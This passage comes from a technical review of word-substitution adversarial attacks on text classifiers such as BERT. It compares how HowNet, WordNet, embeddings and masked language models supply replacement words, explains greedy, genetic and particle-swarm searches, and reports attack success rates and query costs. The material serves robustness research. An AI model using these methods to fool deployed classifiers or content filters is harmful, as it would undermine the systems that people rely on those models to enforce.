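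A stricter cosine limit does not remove every kind of bad candidate. Chiang and Lee tested how well the cosine separates synonyms in the right sense from other words, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.980 against antonyms, but this is less impressive because the antonyms came from WordNet, which had also supplied antonyms for counter-fitting. Against synonyms of the wrong sense, it scored only 0.627. Against other forms of the same word, such as a different tense, it scored 0.433, so these forms tend to be closer to the original word than real synonyms are. Raising the limit can therefore fill the list with grammatical errors. TextFooler-Adj, whose minimum cosine is 0.9, changed "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted" in a headline.

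Embeddings can mix up a word's senses because each spelling has only one vector. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, give the example "The restaurant service was poor", where an embedding may suggest replacing "poor" with "broke", a synonym only in the sense of having no money. A third word can also cause the confusion. Zang and colleagues show that the embedding method offers "shoemaker" as a replacement for "pie", probably because "cobbler" means both a fruit dessert and a person who mends shoes. The single vector for "cobbler" represents both meanings, so it can bring the neighbours of one close to the neighbours of the other.

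### Candidates from a masked language model

A masked language model gives every item in its vocabulary a probability of filling a position in a sentence, so the candidates for replacing a word can change from one sentence to the next. In "The restaurant service was poor", the context makes words that describe service, such as "terrible", more likely candidates to replace "poor".

BAE masks the word to be replaced and takes BERT's 50 most probable predictions. BERT predicts these words from the context alone, so Garg and Ramakrishnan rely on later filters to remove opposites such as "bad" for "good". BAE rejects words whose part of speech differs from the original word's, and it rejects sentences whose similarity to the original sentence, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, is below 0.8.

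BERT-Attack leaves the original word in place when it uses BERT to predict replacements for it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) explain why in *BERT-ATTACK*, using the sentence "I like the cat". If the attack hid "cat", "dog" would fit just as well, but leaving "cat" visible makes BERT more likely to predict words of similar meaning. It also saves time, because BERT can produce predictions for every position in one pass. The original papers make clear that BAE hides the word and BERT-Attack does not, although Chiang and Lee describe the two attacks the other way round.

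BERT-Attack handles rare words separately because BERT splits them into pieces. It takes the top K predictions for each piece and considers every combination, so a word of t pieces has K^t possible replacements. With K = 48, the setting that *BERT is Robust!* reports, two pieces give 2,304 combinations and three give 110,592. The attack ranks the combinations by the probability BERT assigns them and keeps the top K.

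BERT can propose a word's opposite even when the original word is left in its input. Li and colleagues therefore remove antonyms using a dictionary, for which they cite the counter-fitting paper, so this attack also draws on lexical knowledge. They apply this filter only in sentiment tasks, not in inference tasks, although an opposite can easily turn entailment into contradiction there. They acknowledge in their conclusion that some candidates are antonyms or unrelated to the original word. In one of their examples, "story" becomes "plot", which is harmless. In another, from an inference task, "Some rooms have balconies" becomes "Many rooms have balconies", which changes the meaning.

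Garg and Ramakrishnan give examples of how the two methods' errors differ. TextFooler changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". The version of BAE that only replaces words changed it to "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". TextFooler's sentence is so garbled that a reader would notice at once, but BAE's is grammatical and natural, so it is easy to miss that "enough" is fainter praise than "many".

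Some recent work has gone back to embeddings for this reason. *HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that match images with captions. It takes every word above a minimum cosine similarity to the original word in the counter-fitted vectors, because a masked language model can complete "I [blank] you" with either "love" or "hate". For words without a counter-fitted vector, it uses BERT-Attack's method.

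### The four sources compared

Embeddings and language models score every word in their vocabulary, so an attacker can get more replacement words by accepting lower scores. HowNet and WordNet record only whether two senses match, so an attacker who wants more words from them has to change the matching rule.

These sources differ in which words they cover. HowNet's editors described names as well as common words. WordNet has no synonyms for many words, and counter-fitted vectors exist only for words in the subtitle vocabulary. A masked language model can predict words at any position in a text.

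HowNet and WordNet list a word's senses separately. The usual attacks merge these senses, but an attacker could keep them apart. Training an embedding blends a word's senses into one vector. A masked language model has no list of senses either, but the surrounding words usually lead it to predict replacements that fit the right sense.

| | HowNet | WordNet | Counter-fitted embeddings | Masked language model |
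|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What counts as similar** | Identical sememes | Membership of the same synonym set | Similar contexts across a large body of text, corrected with word lists | High probability in this sentence |
| **Treatment of senses** | Separate entries, merged by the attack | Separate sets, merged by the attack | One vector for all senses | No list of senses; context favours one |
| **Use of context** | None | None | None in the vectors; some attacks check the fit afterwards | Built into every prediction |
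| **Coverage** | Annotated words, including many names | Poor for names and many common nouns | Words in a fixed vocabulary | Any position; rare words need extra steps |
| **Can the attacker enlarge the set?** | Only with a looser matching rule | Only by adding other relations | Yes, with more neighbours or a lower cosine limit | Yes, with more predictions |
| **Typical error** | Co-hyponym: "apple" to "pear" | Wrong sense: "dog" to "frank" | Related word or wrong sense: "poor" to "broke" | Fits but changes the meaning: "good" to "bad" |

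## What the candidate sets contain when inspected

The easiest property of a candidate set to check is its length. Zang and colleagues counted the average number of replacements per word on all three of their datasets:

| Source | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings with a language model | 3.44 | 3.27 | 3.42 |
| WordNet | 3.55 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| HowNet | 13.92 | 10.97 | 12.87 |

HowNet supplies about four times as many candidate words as WordNet. The embedding counts mostly reflect the attack's limit of four words per position. Zang and colleagues raised this limit to ten when they loosened the attack's settings.

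*LEAP* (2023), which describes a tool for testing language software, uses WordNet partly on the grounds that HowNet's search space is "too small" because it leaves out related words such as antonyms. But the tool takes only synonyms from WordNet, so WordNet's antonyms add nothing to its lists. The counts above also suggest that HowNet's search space is larger than WordNet's for English words under the rule of identical sememes.

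### The lists for "pie"

Candidate lists can vary widely in length even when they average 11 or 14 words. Zang and colleagues print the candidates for "pie" in an SST-2 sentence about a woman who "breaks the pie dish". WordNet has none. The embedding method gives "tart", "pizza", "apple", "shoemaker", "cake" and "cheesecake". These six exceed the attack's limit of four, so the list probably dates from before the language model's final filtering. HowNet gives "cheese", "popcorn", "ham", "cream", "break" (perhaps a misprint for "bread"), "cake", "pizza", "chocolate" and 55 more.

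"Pie" therefore has 63 candidates. One word with 63 candidates and five with none would average 10.5, close to the SST-2 figure, so a typical word may have far fewer than 11. If all 63 match the same sense of "pie", they form a class of 64 words with it, and any word in the class can replace any other. "Ham" could become "chocolate", for example. The class would allow 64 × 63 = 4,032 substitutions.

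Zang and colleagues judge many of the HowNet words appropriate and many of the embedding words improper. Whether they are right depends on what a replacement has to preserve. SST-2 is a sentiment task, and none of the words named above, even in "shoemaker dish", would change the sentiment of the sentence. If a replacement only has to preserve the label, there is therefore no reason to prefer the HowNet list.

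The HowNet words do even worse at preserving meaning. A cheese dish, a popcorn dish and a ham dish are all different from a pie dish. The closest replacement is probably "tart", from the embedding list. In an inference task, replacing "pie" with "cheese" can turn entailment into contradiction, so many of the HowNet words would also fail to preserve the label.

The verdict makes more sense if "appropriate" means that the new sentence describes something plausible, since people do break cheese dishes. Plausibility is a reasonable requirement for text that should look natural, but it is weaker than synonymy and does not support the method's premise that words with the same sememes have the same meaning.

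The two lists for "pie" share at least "cake" and "pizza". *SemRoDe* (2024), a paper on training models to resist word substitutions, measures such overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words that two lists share by the number of different words in both together:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. *SemRoDe* compares counter-fitted embeddings, WordNet, a contextual model's vocabulary and ordinary GloVe. Their vocabularies overlap a good deal. Almost half of the words with counter-fitted vectors (31,233 of 65,713) are also in WordNet. But the sources mostly give different replacements for the same word.

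The low index is partly due to differences in list length. Even if HowNet's 63 words for "pie" included all six embedding candidates, the index would be only 6/63, or about 0.1. A low index shows that two sources give the attacker different options, but not which options are better.

### What the attacks chose

Zang and colleagues also print six texts as altered by three complete attacks. Each attack combines one source with its own search method, so the examples illustrate typical errors but can't show how common they are. They include these replacements:

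| Original | Embeddings | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| one of the **worst** films | biggest | tough | seediest |
| this is the **best** … flick | higher | respectable | bestest |
| **full** of dread | total | broad | ample |
| utter **lack** of **tension** | absence, stress | want, (unchanged) | dearth, (unchanged) |
| a couple **get** their pictures taken | (unchanged) | puzzle | (unchanged) |

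"Biggest" is another superlative that people often apply to films, and embeddings place such words nearby. It removes the criticism, so someone reading the phrase alone would no longer call it negative. "Tough" presumably comes from a different sense of "bad", and it also lacks the superlative ending. "Seediest" keeps both the ending and the disapproval, so it preserves the label best of the three, but it changes the meaning by describing the film as sordid when the reviewer had only called it bad.

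The examples also confirm that missing inflection causes many of WordNet's visible errors. In the same reviews, "is the best" becomes "embody the respectable", and "spots were lee showing" becomes "spots follow lee present". HowNet's inflection step mostly avoids such errors, but "bestest" probably arose because the program treated "best" as a new word and added a superlative ending.

"Puzzle" is a synonym of "get" only in the sense of baffling someone, as in "that one gets me". The HowNet attack did not change "get", but it changed "look on" to "stare on" and "married couple" to "wedding couple". These phrases are slightly odd, but the premise describes a bride and groom, so the hypothesis still follows from it. The embedding attack made the same two changes and also turned "two boys" into "two man", which makes both the grammar and the entailment doubtful.

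One inference example has a doubtful label, which no source of replacements could fix. The premise says that a woman is holding a dog on a leash, and the hypothesis says that a man is holding a leash on someone else's dog. All three attacks move the victim model from entailment to contradiction, and Zang and colleagues count this as success because they attacked only examples that the model had classified correctly. Most readers would probably choose contradiction for the original pair. HowNet replaces "dog" with "canine", a good synonym, but the model's new answer may be more accurate than its original one.

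Replacing one word at a time can also break up fixed phrases, whichever list the words come from. Yang and colleagues give the examples "Fresh York" for "New York" and "tall school" for "high school". Their attack first looks for a WordNet synonym of each two-word phrase, and replaces single words only if it finds none. This turns "high school" into "secondary school", a clear improvement, but it also turns "New York" into "Empire State" in the dateline of a business story. "Empire State" is a nickname for the state, whereas a dateline normally names the city, so a phrase can be replaced in the wrong sense just as a single word can.

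### Right-sense and wrong-sense synonyms

Chiang and Lee measured how common wrong-sense replacements are in an existing collection of altered news reports. PWWS, the WordNet attack, had generated the reports to fool a BERT model that sorts news from the AG News dataset into four topics. The collection contains 4,140 successful attacks with 26,600 replaced words. For each replaced word, Chiang and Lee used NLTK to identify its sense in the original sentence, then checked whether the replacement belonged to the synonym set for that sense or for another one. They grouped inflected and derived forms of the original word separately.

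Only 20.2% of the replacements matched the sense in the sentence. Another 75.4% were synonyms of a different sense, and 3.8% were inflected or derived forms. Chiang and Lee give the example "I highly recommend it". WordNet's only synonym for that sense of "recommend" is "commend", but the candidate set also includes "urge" and "advocate", which are synonyms of another sense. In the attacked news reports, "around the world" became "around the cosmos", and in a report that a scientist had analysed a politician's blood, "blood" became "lineage".

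A second count in the paper's appendix covers the same 26,600 words but adds a category for replacements with no listed relation to the original. By this count, 16.2% of replacements are in the right sense, 73.2% are in the wrong sense and 6.7% have no listed relation. Attacks on three other victim models gave similar results, with 70% to 75% in the wrong sense.

These percentages describe the words PWWS selected. The percentages for the full candidate sets may differ, because a word from the wrong sense may often lower the victim model's confidence more than a true synonym.

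For the other sources, Chiang and Lee looked at the candidates themselves. They took the words that TextFooler had changed in AG News and retrieved 30 candidates for each, before any similarity checks. The average list contained:

| Type of candidate | Counter-fitted vectors | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym, another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
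| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Inflected or derived form | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Other | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

An attacker would have to search four or five of the counter-fitted lists to find one synonym in the right sense, and about twelve of the lists BERT produces when the word is masked. The zero for antonyms in the first column is expected because counter-fitting used WordNet's antonyms to push those words apart.

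In the first two rows, right-sense words make up only 18% or 19% of the synonyms in all three columns. This is surprising because BERT makes its predictions from the sentence, so it should produce a higher share of right-sense synonyms than the vectors, which ignore the sentence. The share for PWWS is 18% in the appendix count and 21% in the main one. One possible explanation is that NLTK often identified the wrong sense. If its choices were close to random, the share would be about the same for every source. The figure of 75% could then be too high, because some good synonyms would count as wrong.

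Human ratings, which do not depend on software to identify the sense, nevertheless suggest that the problem is real. For *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, people rated from 1 to 7 whether replacements preserved meaning, seeing some word pairs alone and others within a short stretch of text. The average for PWWS was 3.83 without context and 2.70 with it, whereas TextFooler's fell only from 3.88 to 3.47. The two BERT-based attacks scored slightly higher with context, though their ratings were low either way. Wrong-sense synonyms would produce the larger drop seen for PWWS, since "world" and "cosmos" look much better as a pair than they do in a news report.

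### What counts as "other"

The largest category in the table, "other", is also the hardest to interpret. It contains words that are not forms of the original word and that WordNet does not list as its synonyms or antonyms, a description that many good replacements would meet. Chiang and Lee describe the words in this category as mostly unrelated to the original, but they acknowledge that they did not ask people to judge them.

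The length of the lists also makes a high number of "other" words almost inevitable. WordNet supplied only about three synonyms per word on average in the datasets that Zang and colleagues used. If words in AG News have a similar number, a list of 30 that contained all of them would still have about 27 places to fill. A few could go to inflected forms or antonyms, but most would have to go to "other" words, however good the source was.

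*What Substitutes Tell Us* (Kremer, Erk and colleagues, 2014) provides a useful comparison with substitutes chosen by people. The researchers asked online workers to replace more than 15,000 words in news and fiction without changing the meaning. Only 9.4% of the single-word substitutes were WordNet synonyms of the original word in any of its senses. About 20% were broader or narrower terms, and 68.9% were in WordNet but had none of these relations to the original. The researchers also checked the 1,398 substitutes for ten of the words by hand and found only 38 errors.

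Many of the remaining substitutes fit one passage but not another. For "charge" in the sense of a person in someone's care, workers suggested "protégé" in one sentence and "underling" in another. WordNet lists neither as a synonym of "charge". By Chiang and Lee's standard, about 90% of the human substitutes would not count as synonyms, close to the 91% of counter-fitted candidates that they class as "other". The "other" category therefore can't be read as a count of bad substitutes.

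Chiang and Lee print complete candidate lists for four words in a headline about a private team that sets a launch date for a spaceflight. The counter-fitted candidates for "team" include "squad" and "group", which fit, but also "appliance", "computers" and "chore". Those for "sets" include "gambling" and "toys". With "private" hidden, BERT's predictions include "google", "baltimore" and "chapter". BERT's lists are noticeably better when the original word is visible, and include "independent" for "private" and "announces" for "sets". Both work in the headline whether or not WordNet lists them as synonyms.

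The usual filters do little to change this mixture. Chiang and Lee also classified the replacements that survived to the end of each attack on the same BERT model:

| Attack | Words replaced | Right sense | Another sense | Inflected or derived | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 26,600 | 16.2% | 73.2% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| TextFooler | 49,510 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 90.9% |
| BAE | 2,380 | 0.9% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 89.4% |
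| TextFooler-Adj | 1,227 | 4.3% | 9.6% | 43.2% | 42.9% |

The "other" category makes up 91% of TextFooler's final choices, the same share as in the unfiltered lists. TextFooler-Adj, which is much stricter, replaces far fewer words, and 43% of its replacements are different forms of the original word, which are often ungrammatical in the sentence.

The table can't show that WordNet is a better source of candidates than embeddings. PWWS draws its candidates from WordNet, so a classification based on WordNet will count most of them as synonyms of some sense of the original word. The other attacks can choose equally suitable words that WordNet omits, and these won't be counted as synonyms.

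### The missing test of HowNet

Chiang and Lee did not test HowNet, and no published study appears to have classified its candidates in the same way. Their scheme would also need another category, because "pear" for "apple" and "cheese" for "pie" would both count as "other", along with any near-synonym found in HowNet but not in WordNet. WordNet's hierarchy could help separate the co-hyponyms from the near-synonyms, and counting the co-hyponyms would directly test the main suspicion about HowNet.

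The nearest existing evidence comes from Chinese. Qiang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Chinese Lexical Simplification*, studied how to replace difficult words with easier ones, using the same sememe rule as Zang and colleagues. Native speakers wrote substitutes that kept the sense of each sentence, and another annotator checked them. The resulting dataset has 524 sentences, with an average of 8.51 substitutes for the difficult word in each. The researchers then compared these substitutes with the candidates from each source. Precision is the share of a source's candidates that people had also suggested, and recall is the share of the human suggestions that the source found:

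| Source | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese synonym dictionary | 40.68% | 27.42% |
| BERT | 31.41% | 26.23% |
| HowNet | 30.76% | 13.24% |
| Embeddings | 19.70% | 35.36% |

The paper may have switched the precision and recall columns for these figures. Qiang and colleagues attribute HowNet's poor recall to lists of "dozens or even hundreds" of words, but long lists should reduce precision, not recall. If the percentages pool all the sentences, the embedding row also implies about 15 candidates per word, although the researchers took only ten. Switching the columns would remove both problems. HowNet would then average about 20 candidates per word and the embedding method about five. The embedding average could be below ten because the researchers also removed words missing from a standard Chinese word list.

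The switch would lower HowNet's precision from 31% to 13% and raise that of embeddings from 20% to 35%, putting HowNet well below embeddings instead of well above them. With or without the switch, HowNet's candidates match human suggestions less often than those from the synonym dictionary or BERT, though the difference from BERT is tiny in the printed figures.

HowNet gave some words hundreds of candidates, but it also had gaps, at least in Chinese. For 28% of the difficult words, it offered none of the substitutes that people had suggested, compared with 19% for the synonym dictionary. Qiang and colleagues report that some common Chinese words, including ones for "rare" and "purely", were missing from HowNet.

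All of these scores probably underestimate the number of good candidates, because people don't think of every suitable word. *Chinese Lexical Substitution* (Qiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that three people working from memory came up with 742 substitutes for 300 words in context. When people judged computer-generated suggestions and added their own, the resulting dataset contained 1,254 substitutes for the same words, and a separate annotator accepted about 91% of them. Some HowNet candidates counted as errors in the 2020 study may therefore have been valid words that nobody had thought of.

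A list with many poor candidates can still be useful if a later step selects the good ones. In the 2020 study, a program ranked candidates by how well they fitted the sentence, how common they were and how close in meaning they were to the original word. When it chose a HowNet candidate, human evaluators judged the replacement correct 79.9% of the time, compared with 70.8% for embeddings, 82.7% for BERT and 91.7% for the synonym dictionary. An attack instead selects candidates by how much they damage the victim model's performance, so it can use poor ones unless a constraint removes them.

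## Attack success when only the source of replacements changes

Measuring how much the source matters to an attacker requires an experiment in which the victim model, the search and the constraints stay fixed and only the source of replacements changes. Zang and colleagues and Yoo and colleagues came closest to this design, and both found that HowNet gave much higher success rates than WordNet or embeddings. Two later papers on more efficient searches, *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) and *PARSE* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), also include results for several sources, but HowNet often comes last in them.

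### How the searches work

Greedy search always keeps the most damaging replacement, so it can settle early on a change that doesn't lead to a successful attack. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the b most damaging texts after each round and trying every further replacement in each. With b = 1, it is the same as greedy search. In a text of W words with T candidates each, greedy search takes up to W × T queries per round and can run for W rounds, so the number of queries grows with W² × T, or b × W² × T for beam search.

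Searches that rank the words first need fewer queries, about W × T. Some rank each word by the effect of deleting it, others by how far the victim model's confidence falls when a placeholder for unknown words replaces it. PWWS multiplies the fall caused by the placeholder by the largest fall that any of the word's candidates can cause, so it has to try all the candidates before making its first change. As a control, Yoo and colleagues also replaced words in random order.

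The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues works with 60 changed texts at a time, for up to 20 rounds. In each round it combines pairs of texts, taking some words from each and favouring the texts that do the most damage. It then replaces one random word in each new text with the most damaging candidate. The best text from each round carries over unchanged to the next.

Particle swarm optimisation dates from 1995 and was inspired by flocks of birds. Originally, a swarm of points moved through a continuous space, with each point drawn towards both the best position it had found and the best that any point had found. Zang, Yang and colleagues (2019) adapted the method to words in *Textual Adversarial Attack as Combinatorial Optimization*, an early draft of the paper on sememe-based attacks. In their version, a position is a whole text. Each word's place in the text is one dimension, and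 its possible values are the original word and its candidate replacements.

The search begins with copies of the original text, each with one word changed. Every place in every copy also gets a random velocity V between −3 and 3. The victim model then scores the texts by its confidence in the wrong label that the attacker wants. If it assigns that label to any of them, the search ends. Otherwise, each velocity changes according to

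V ← ωV + (1 − ω)[e(p, x) + e(g, x)]

Here x is the word now in that place, p is the word there in the best version of this text so far, and g is the word there in the best text of the whole swarm. The function e compares two words. The text then copies the word from the best texts with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−V))

V is limited to values between −3 and 3, so this probability stays between 0.047 and 0.953. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the 20 rounds, so the texts vary more freely at first and follow the best ones more closely later.

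The draft sets e to 1 when the two words are the same and to −1 when they differ. These signs are probably the wrong way round, because they make a text least likely to copy words from the best texts where it differs from them. With the signs swapped, the velocity of a word that differs from both best versions moves towards 2, which gives a copying probability of 0.88. For a word that matches both, the probability moves towards 0.12, but copying would change nothing there.

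Copying only recombines words that the swarm already contains. New replacements enter through mutation, which changes one word of a text. The probability of mutation is 1 minus the modification rate, the share of words that differ from the original. A ten-word text with three changed words mutates with probability 0.7, and one with eight changed words with probability 0.2. This slows the accumulation of changes.

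For an eight-word text with eleven candidates per word, the formulas give about 88 queries for a fixed ranking, 704 for greedy search, 13,200 for the genetic algorithm and 105,600 for the particle swarm. These are upper limits, since every search stops as soon as it succeeds.

None of these methods depends on where the candidates come from. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024), for instance, uses the same kind of particle swarm to search through words that a reader would associate with the original. Constraints need to be checked on combined texts too, because two texts can each pass a similarity check while a combination of them fails it. The original programs for both population methods did not test the combinations, so Yoo and colleagues added that test to make all their searches cover the same texts.

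### Three sources in one experiment

Zang and colleagues combined three sources with three searches: greedy, genetic and particle swarm. With greedy search against BERT, the attack success rates were:

| Source | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings with a language model | 62.5% | 56.2% | 42.4% |
| WordNet | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| HowNet | 80.5% | 74.8% | 66.3% |

The order was the same against the BiLSTM, where HowNet led WordNet by 8 to 14 points. With the particle swarm, HowNet again beat WordNet against both victim models on all three datasets. On IMDB, success rates with both sources were so close to 100% that there was little room for a difference. On SNLI, the swarm fooled BERT 78.9% of the time with HowNet and 62.6% with WordNet.

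The success rates for two of the nine combinations are unusable because the paper prints the same six figures for embeddings with the particle swarm as for HowNet with the genetic algorithm. The modification rates and other quality scores of the two combinations differ, so one set of success rates must be a copying error.

The early draft tested all three sources with both population methods on 1,000 SST sentences, which fills part of the gap. Against a BiLSTM, the genetic algorithm succeeded 92.6% of the time with HowNet, 74.9% with embeddings and 73.8% with WordNet. The particle swarm reached 94.6%, 82.9% and 82.5%, in the same order. HowNet therefore leads in every usable comparison in both versions, but WordNet's lead over embeddings is absent from the draft, where the two were nearly equal.

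How much the source matters also depends on the length of the text. On IMDB, changing the search from greedy to particle swarm raised WordNet's success rate against BERT by 23 points, while switching from WordNet to HowNet with greedy search raised it by only 7.5. On SNLI, the better search added 10 points and the larger source almost 14. Even with three candidates per word, a 234-word film review has vastly more possible combinations than an eight-word hypothesis, so a thorough search of the review can make up for short candidate lists.

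Zang and colleagues also tested whether texts that fooled one victim model would fool the other, comparing complete attacks that each had their own source of replacements and search method. Texts from the HowNet attack left the second model with the lowest accuracy in five of six cases, but the margin over the WordNet attack was often small. On SST-2, for example, texts made to fool the BiLSTM left BERT with 64.7% accuracy when the words came from HowNet and 64.9% when they came from WordNet. Transfer is also hard to interpret when a replacement may have changed the correct label, because two models that both correctly changed their predictions would count as fooled.

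### A wider comparison

Yoo and colleagues tested more search methods on five combinations of victim model and dataset. The datasets were SNLI, restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, and MR, a collection of single sentences from film reviews. Their embeddings were counter-fitted GloVe vectors. The first three columns of figures below come from greedy search. The last two compare random-order replacement from HowNet with the most successful search over embeddings.

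| Victim and dataset | Embeddings | WordNet | HowNet | HowNet, random order | Embeddings, best search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp | 39.5% | 63.2% | 93.2% | 72.3% | 47.2% |
| BERT, MR | 20.6% | 59.4% | 78.6% | 48.8% | 21.8% |
| BERT, SNLI | 19.8% | 49.6% | 87.3% | 82.6% | 20.1% |
| LSTM, Yelp | 53.0% | 80.0% | 98.2% | 88.3% | 54.9% |
| LSTM, MR | 38.4% | 74.2% | 87.6% | 68.0% | 39.0% |

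Replacing words with substitutes from HowNet in random order beat the best search over embeddings by at least 25 points in all five settings. The choice of search made little difference to the embedding results. On SNLI, the weakest search over embeddings fooled BERT 18.3% of the time and the strongest 20.1%. The gap was presumably small because so few texts were permitted that every search could find most of the ones that worked.

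HowNet's advantage over WordNet was less consistent. Against BERT on MR, the random order and both simple rankings did slightly better with WordNet, although greedy search did 19 points better with HowNet. The sentence-similarity check may explain this. Each replacement uses up some of the similarity a text is allowed to lose, so starting with a useless replacement can block damaging ones later. Greedy search avoids this by making the most damaging change first. A single word barely affects the similarity score of a long Yelp review, and on Yelp the simple rankings with HowNet came within two points of greedy search against BERT.

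### The effect of longer lists

In the experiments by Zang and colleagues, HowNet offered about four times as many candidates per word as WordNet, and they attribute its high success rates to this. This is plausible, but it weakens the comparison as evidence about the quality of HowNet's words, because attacks using random words would also succeed more often with more candidates to try.

Zang and colleagues came close to testing the effect of length when they loosened the settings of the embedding attack. They raised the number of neighbours from 8 to 20, the permitted distance from 0.5 to 1 (roughly a fall in minimum cosine from 0.88 to 0.5) and the number of words kept after filtering from 4 to 10. The source and the genetic search stayed the same. Against BERT, the results were:

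| Dataset | Embeddings, original settings | Embeddings, loosened | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 87.5% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| SST-2 | 66.2% | 83.5% | 78.4% |
| SNLI | 44.3% | 62.9% | 56.0% |

With looser limits, the attack went from behind WordNet to ahead of it on every dataset, and also against the BiLSTM. The ranking of these two sources therefore depended on three numbers that the experimenters were free to choose. The looser limits also admitted more distant words, and label preservation got worse.

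On SST-2, the loosened attack fooled the BiLSTM 90.3% of the time. It allowed up to ten replacements per position, close to HowNet's average of eleven on that dataset. In the early draft, HowNet reached 92.6% with the same type of victim model and the same search method. The comparison is rough because the two versions of the experiment differ in other ways, but it suggests that most of HowNet's lead over embeddings came from the limit of four words.

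List length does not fully explain attack success. WordNet and the original embedding attack supplied lists of almost the same length, a little over three words on average, yet greedy search against BERT succeeded 8 to 11 percentage points more often with WordNet. The embedding attack used a language model to remove words that fitted the sentence badly. The WordNet lists had no such filter and contained many synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. Changing "worst films" to "tough films", for example, may fool a classifier more easily than using a faithful synonym of "worst", because "tough" is a poorer substitute.

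In the experiments by Yoo and colleagues, the number of queries roughly indicates how many replacements passed the checks. Greedy search begins by submitting every permitted single replacement, so the average number of queries is at least the average number of permitted replacements. Against BERT on MR, greedy search used 35 queries per successful attack with embeddings, 69 with WordNet and 214 with HowNet. An MR sentence has about 18 words, so the embedding attack had at most about two permitted replacements per word. In all five settings, the sources rank in the same order by queries as by success rate.

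A direct test would cut every list of replacements to the same length before the attack, for example by drawing three candidates at random from each source. None of these experiments did this.

### The effect of different checks

Yoo and colleagues wanted to compare search methods, and they used different constraints for each source. Replacements from all three sources had to match the original word's part of speech. For embeddings, the replacement also needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, and the new text needed a BERTScore of at least 0.9 against the original text. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are by matching their words according to the vectors that a BERT-type model gives them in context. For HowNet, the only other requirement was the same BERTScore threshold. For WordNet, the Universal Sentence Encoder vectors of the two texts needed a similarity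 of at least 0.9, which is on a different scale from BERTScore.

The minimum word similarity applies only to embedding neighbours, and at 0.9 it is as strict as TextFooler-Adj's. Yoo and colleagues did not apply it to HowNet and WordNet because some words in them might have no vector, and because they assumed that words from a curated knowledge base are similar in meaning. That assumption is weak for HowNet, as pairs such as "pie" and "cheese" show. The comparison between HowNet and WordNet has a smaller flaw of the same kind, because a threshold of 0.9 may not be equally strict on different similarity scales.

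Filters on replacements can change an attack's success rate considerably, even when the search and source stay the same. Maheshwary and colleagues attacked BERT with one search method and one source, counter-fitted embeddings, but used two sets of filters to match the conditions of two older attacks. The attack succeeded on 98.4% of IMDB reviews with TextFooler's filters and 71.1% with those of Alzantot and colleagues. This 27-point difference is larger than any gap between sources in the greedy-search results of Zang and colleagues.

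The same paper reports HowNet and WordNet results with the same search. The listed checks for HowNet were the same as for TextFooler's embeddings, a matching part of speech and a sentence similarity of at least 0.84. For WordNet, only the part of speech had to match. On long reviews, the three sources had similar success rates against BERT, at 96% to 98% on IMDB and 92% to 93% on Yelp. The rates differed more on MNLI, an inference dataset with more varied texts than SNLI, where the attack changed only the premise. Embeddings succeeded 86.2% of the time, HowNet 56.1%, and WordNet, without the sentence similarity check, 95.1%.

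Zhan and colleagues filtered replacements from HowNet and GloVe vectors in the same way, by part of speech and by sentence similarity, which had to exceed 90% as measured by BERT. On Yelp, greedy search succeeded more than 96% of the time with either source. On MR, GloVe did better with every search method. Greedy search fooled an LSTM 88.9% of the time with GloVe and 81.7% with HowNet. The gap was wider for TextCNN, a convolutional network, at 88.6% with GloVe and 77.7% with HowNet.

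HowNet therefore leads in two of these experiments and comes last in the other two:

| Experiment | Checks | Embeddings | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zang and colleagues, BERT on SNLI | Extra filters for embeddings | 42.4% | 66.3% | 52.7% |
| Yoo and colleagues, BERT on SNLI | Strictest for embeddings | 19.8% | 87.3% | 49.6% |
| Maheshwary and colleagues, BERT on MNLI | Same listed checks for embeddings and HowNet, fewer for WordNet | 86.2% | 56.1% | 95.1% |
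| Zhan and colleagues, LSTM on MR | Same for both sources | 88.9% | 81.7% | Not tested |

The last two experiments do not prove that embeddings are the better source. TextFooler's method starts from up to 50 neighbours, so its lists can be much longer than HowNet's. Zhan and colleagues' greedy search on MR used 489 queries per text with GloVe and 253 with HowNet, which suggests that GloVe now supplied more permitted words. They also describe their vectors only as GloVe and do not mention counter-fitting. If the vectors were not counter-fitted, the lists probably contained many antonyms. Substituting an antonym is the surest way to change a sentiment classifier's answer, but it often changes the correct answer too.

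Across these experiments, when one source had far more permitted replacements than another, it usually had the higher success rate. That source was HowNet in some experiments and embeddings in others. Success rates alone therefore do not show that words with identical sememes are especially good at exposing a model's errors.

Zhan and colleagues also ran their searches on BAE's candidates, which come from a masked language model. Greedy search on MR succeeded 77.4% of the time against the LSTM and 75.1% against TextCNN, a few points lower than with HowNet in both cases. They kept BAE's own constraints, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one by Yoo and colleagues.

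### What the attacks cost

Large candidate sets give an attack more chances to succeed, but a thorough search has to pay for them in queries. For an attacker who uses a commercial service, every query costs money and time and may attract attention. Yoo and colleagues report the following for BERT on Yelp:

| Search | HowNet: success | HowNet: queries | WordNet: success | WordNet: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
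| Random order | 72.3% | 279 | 53.9% | 118 |
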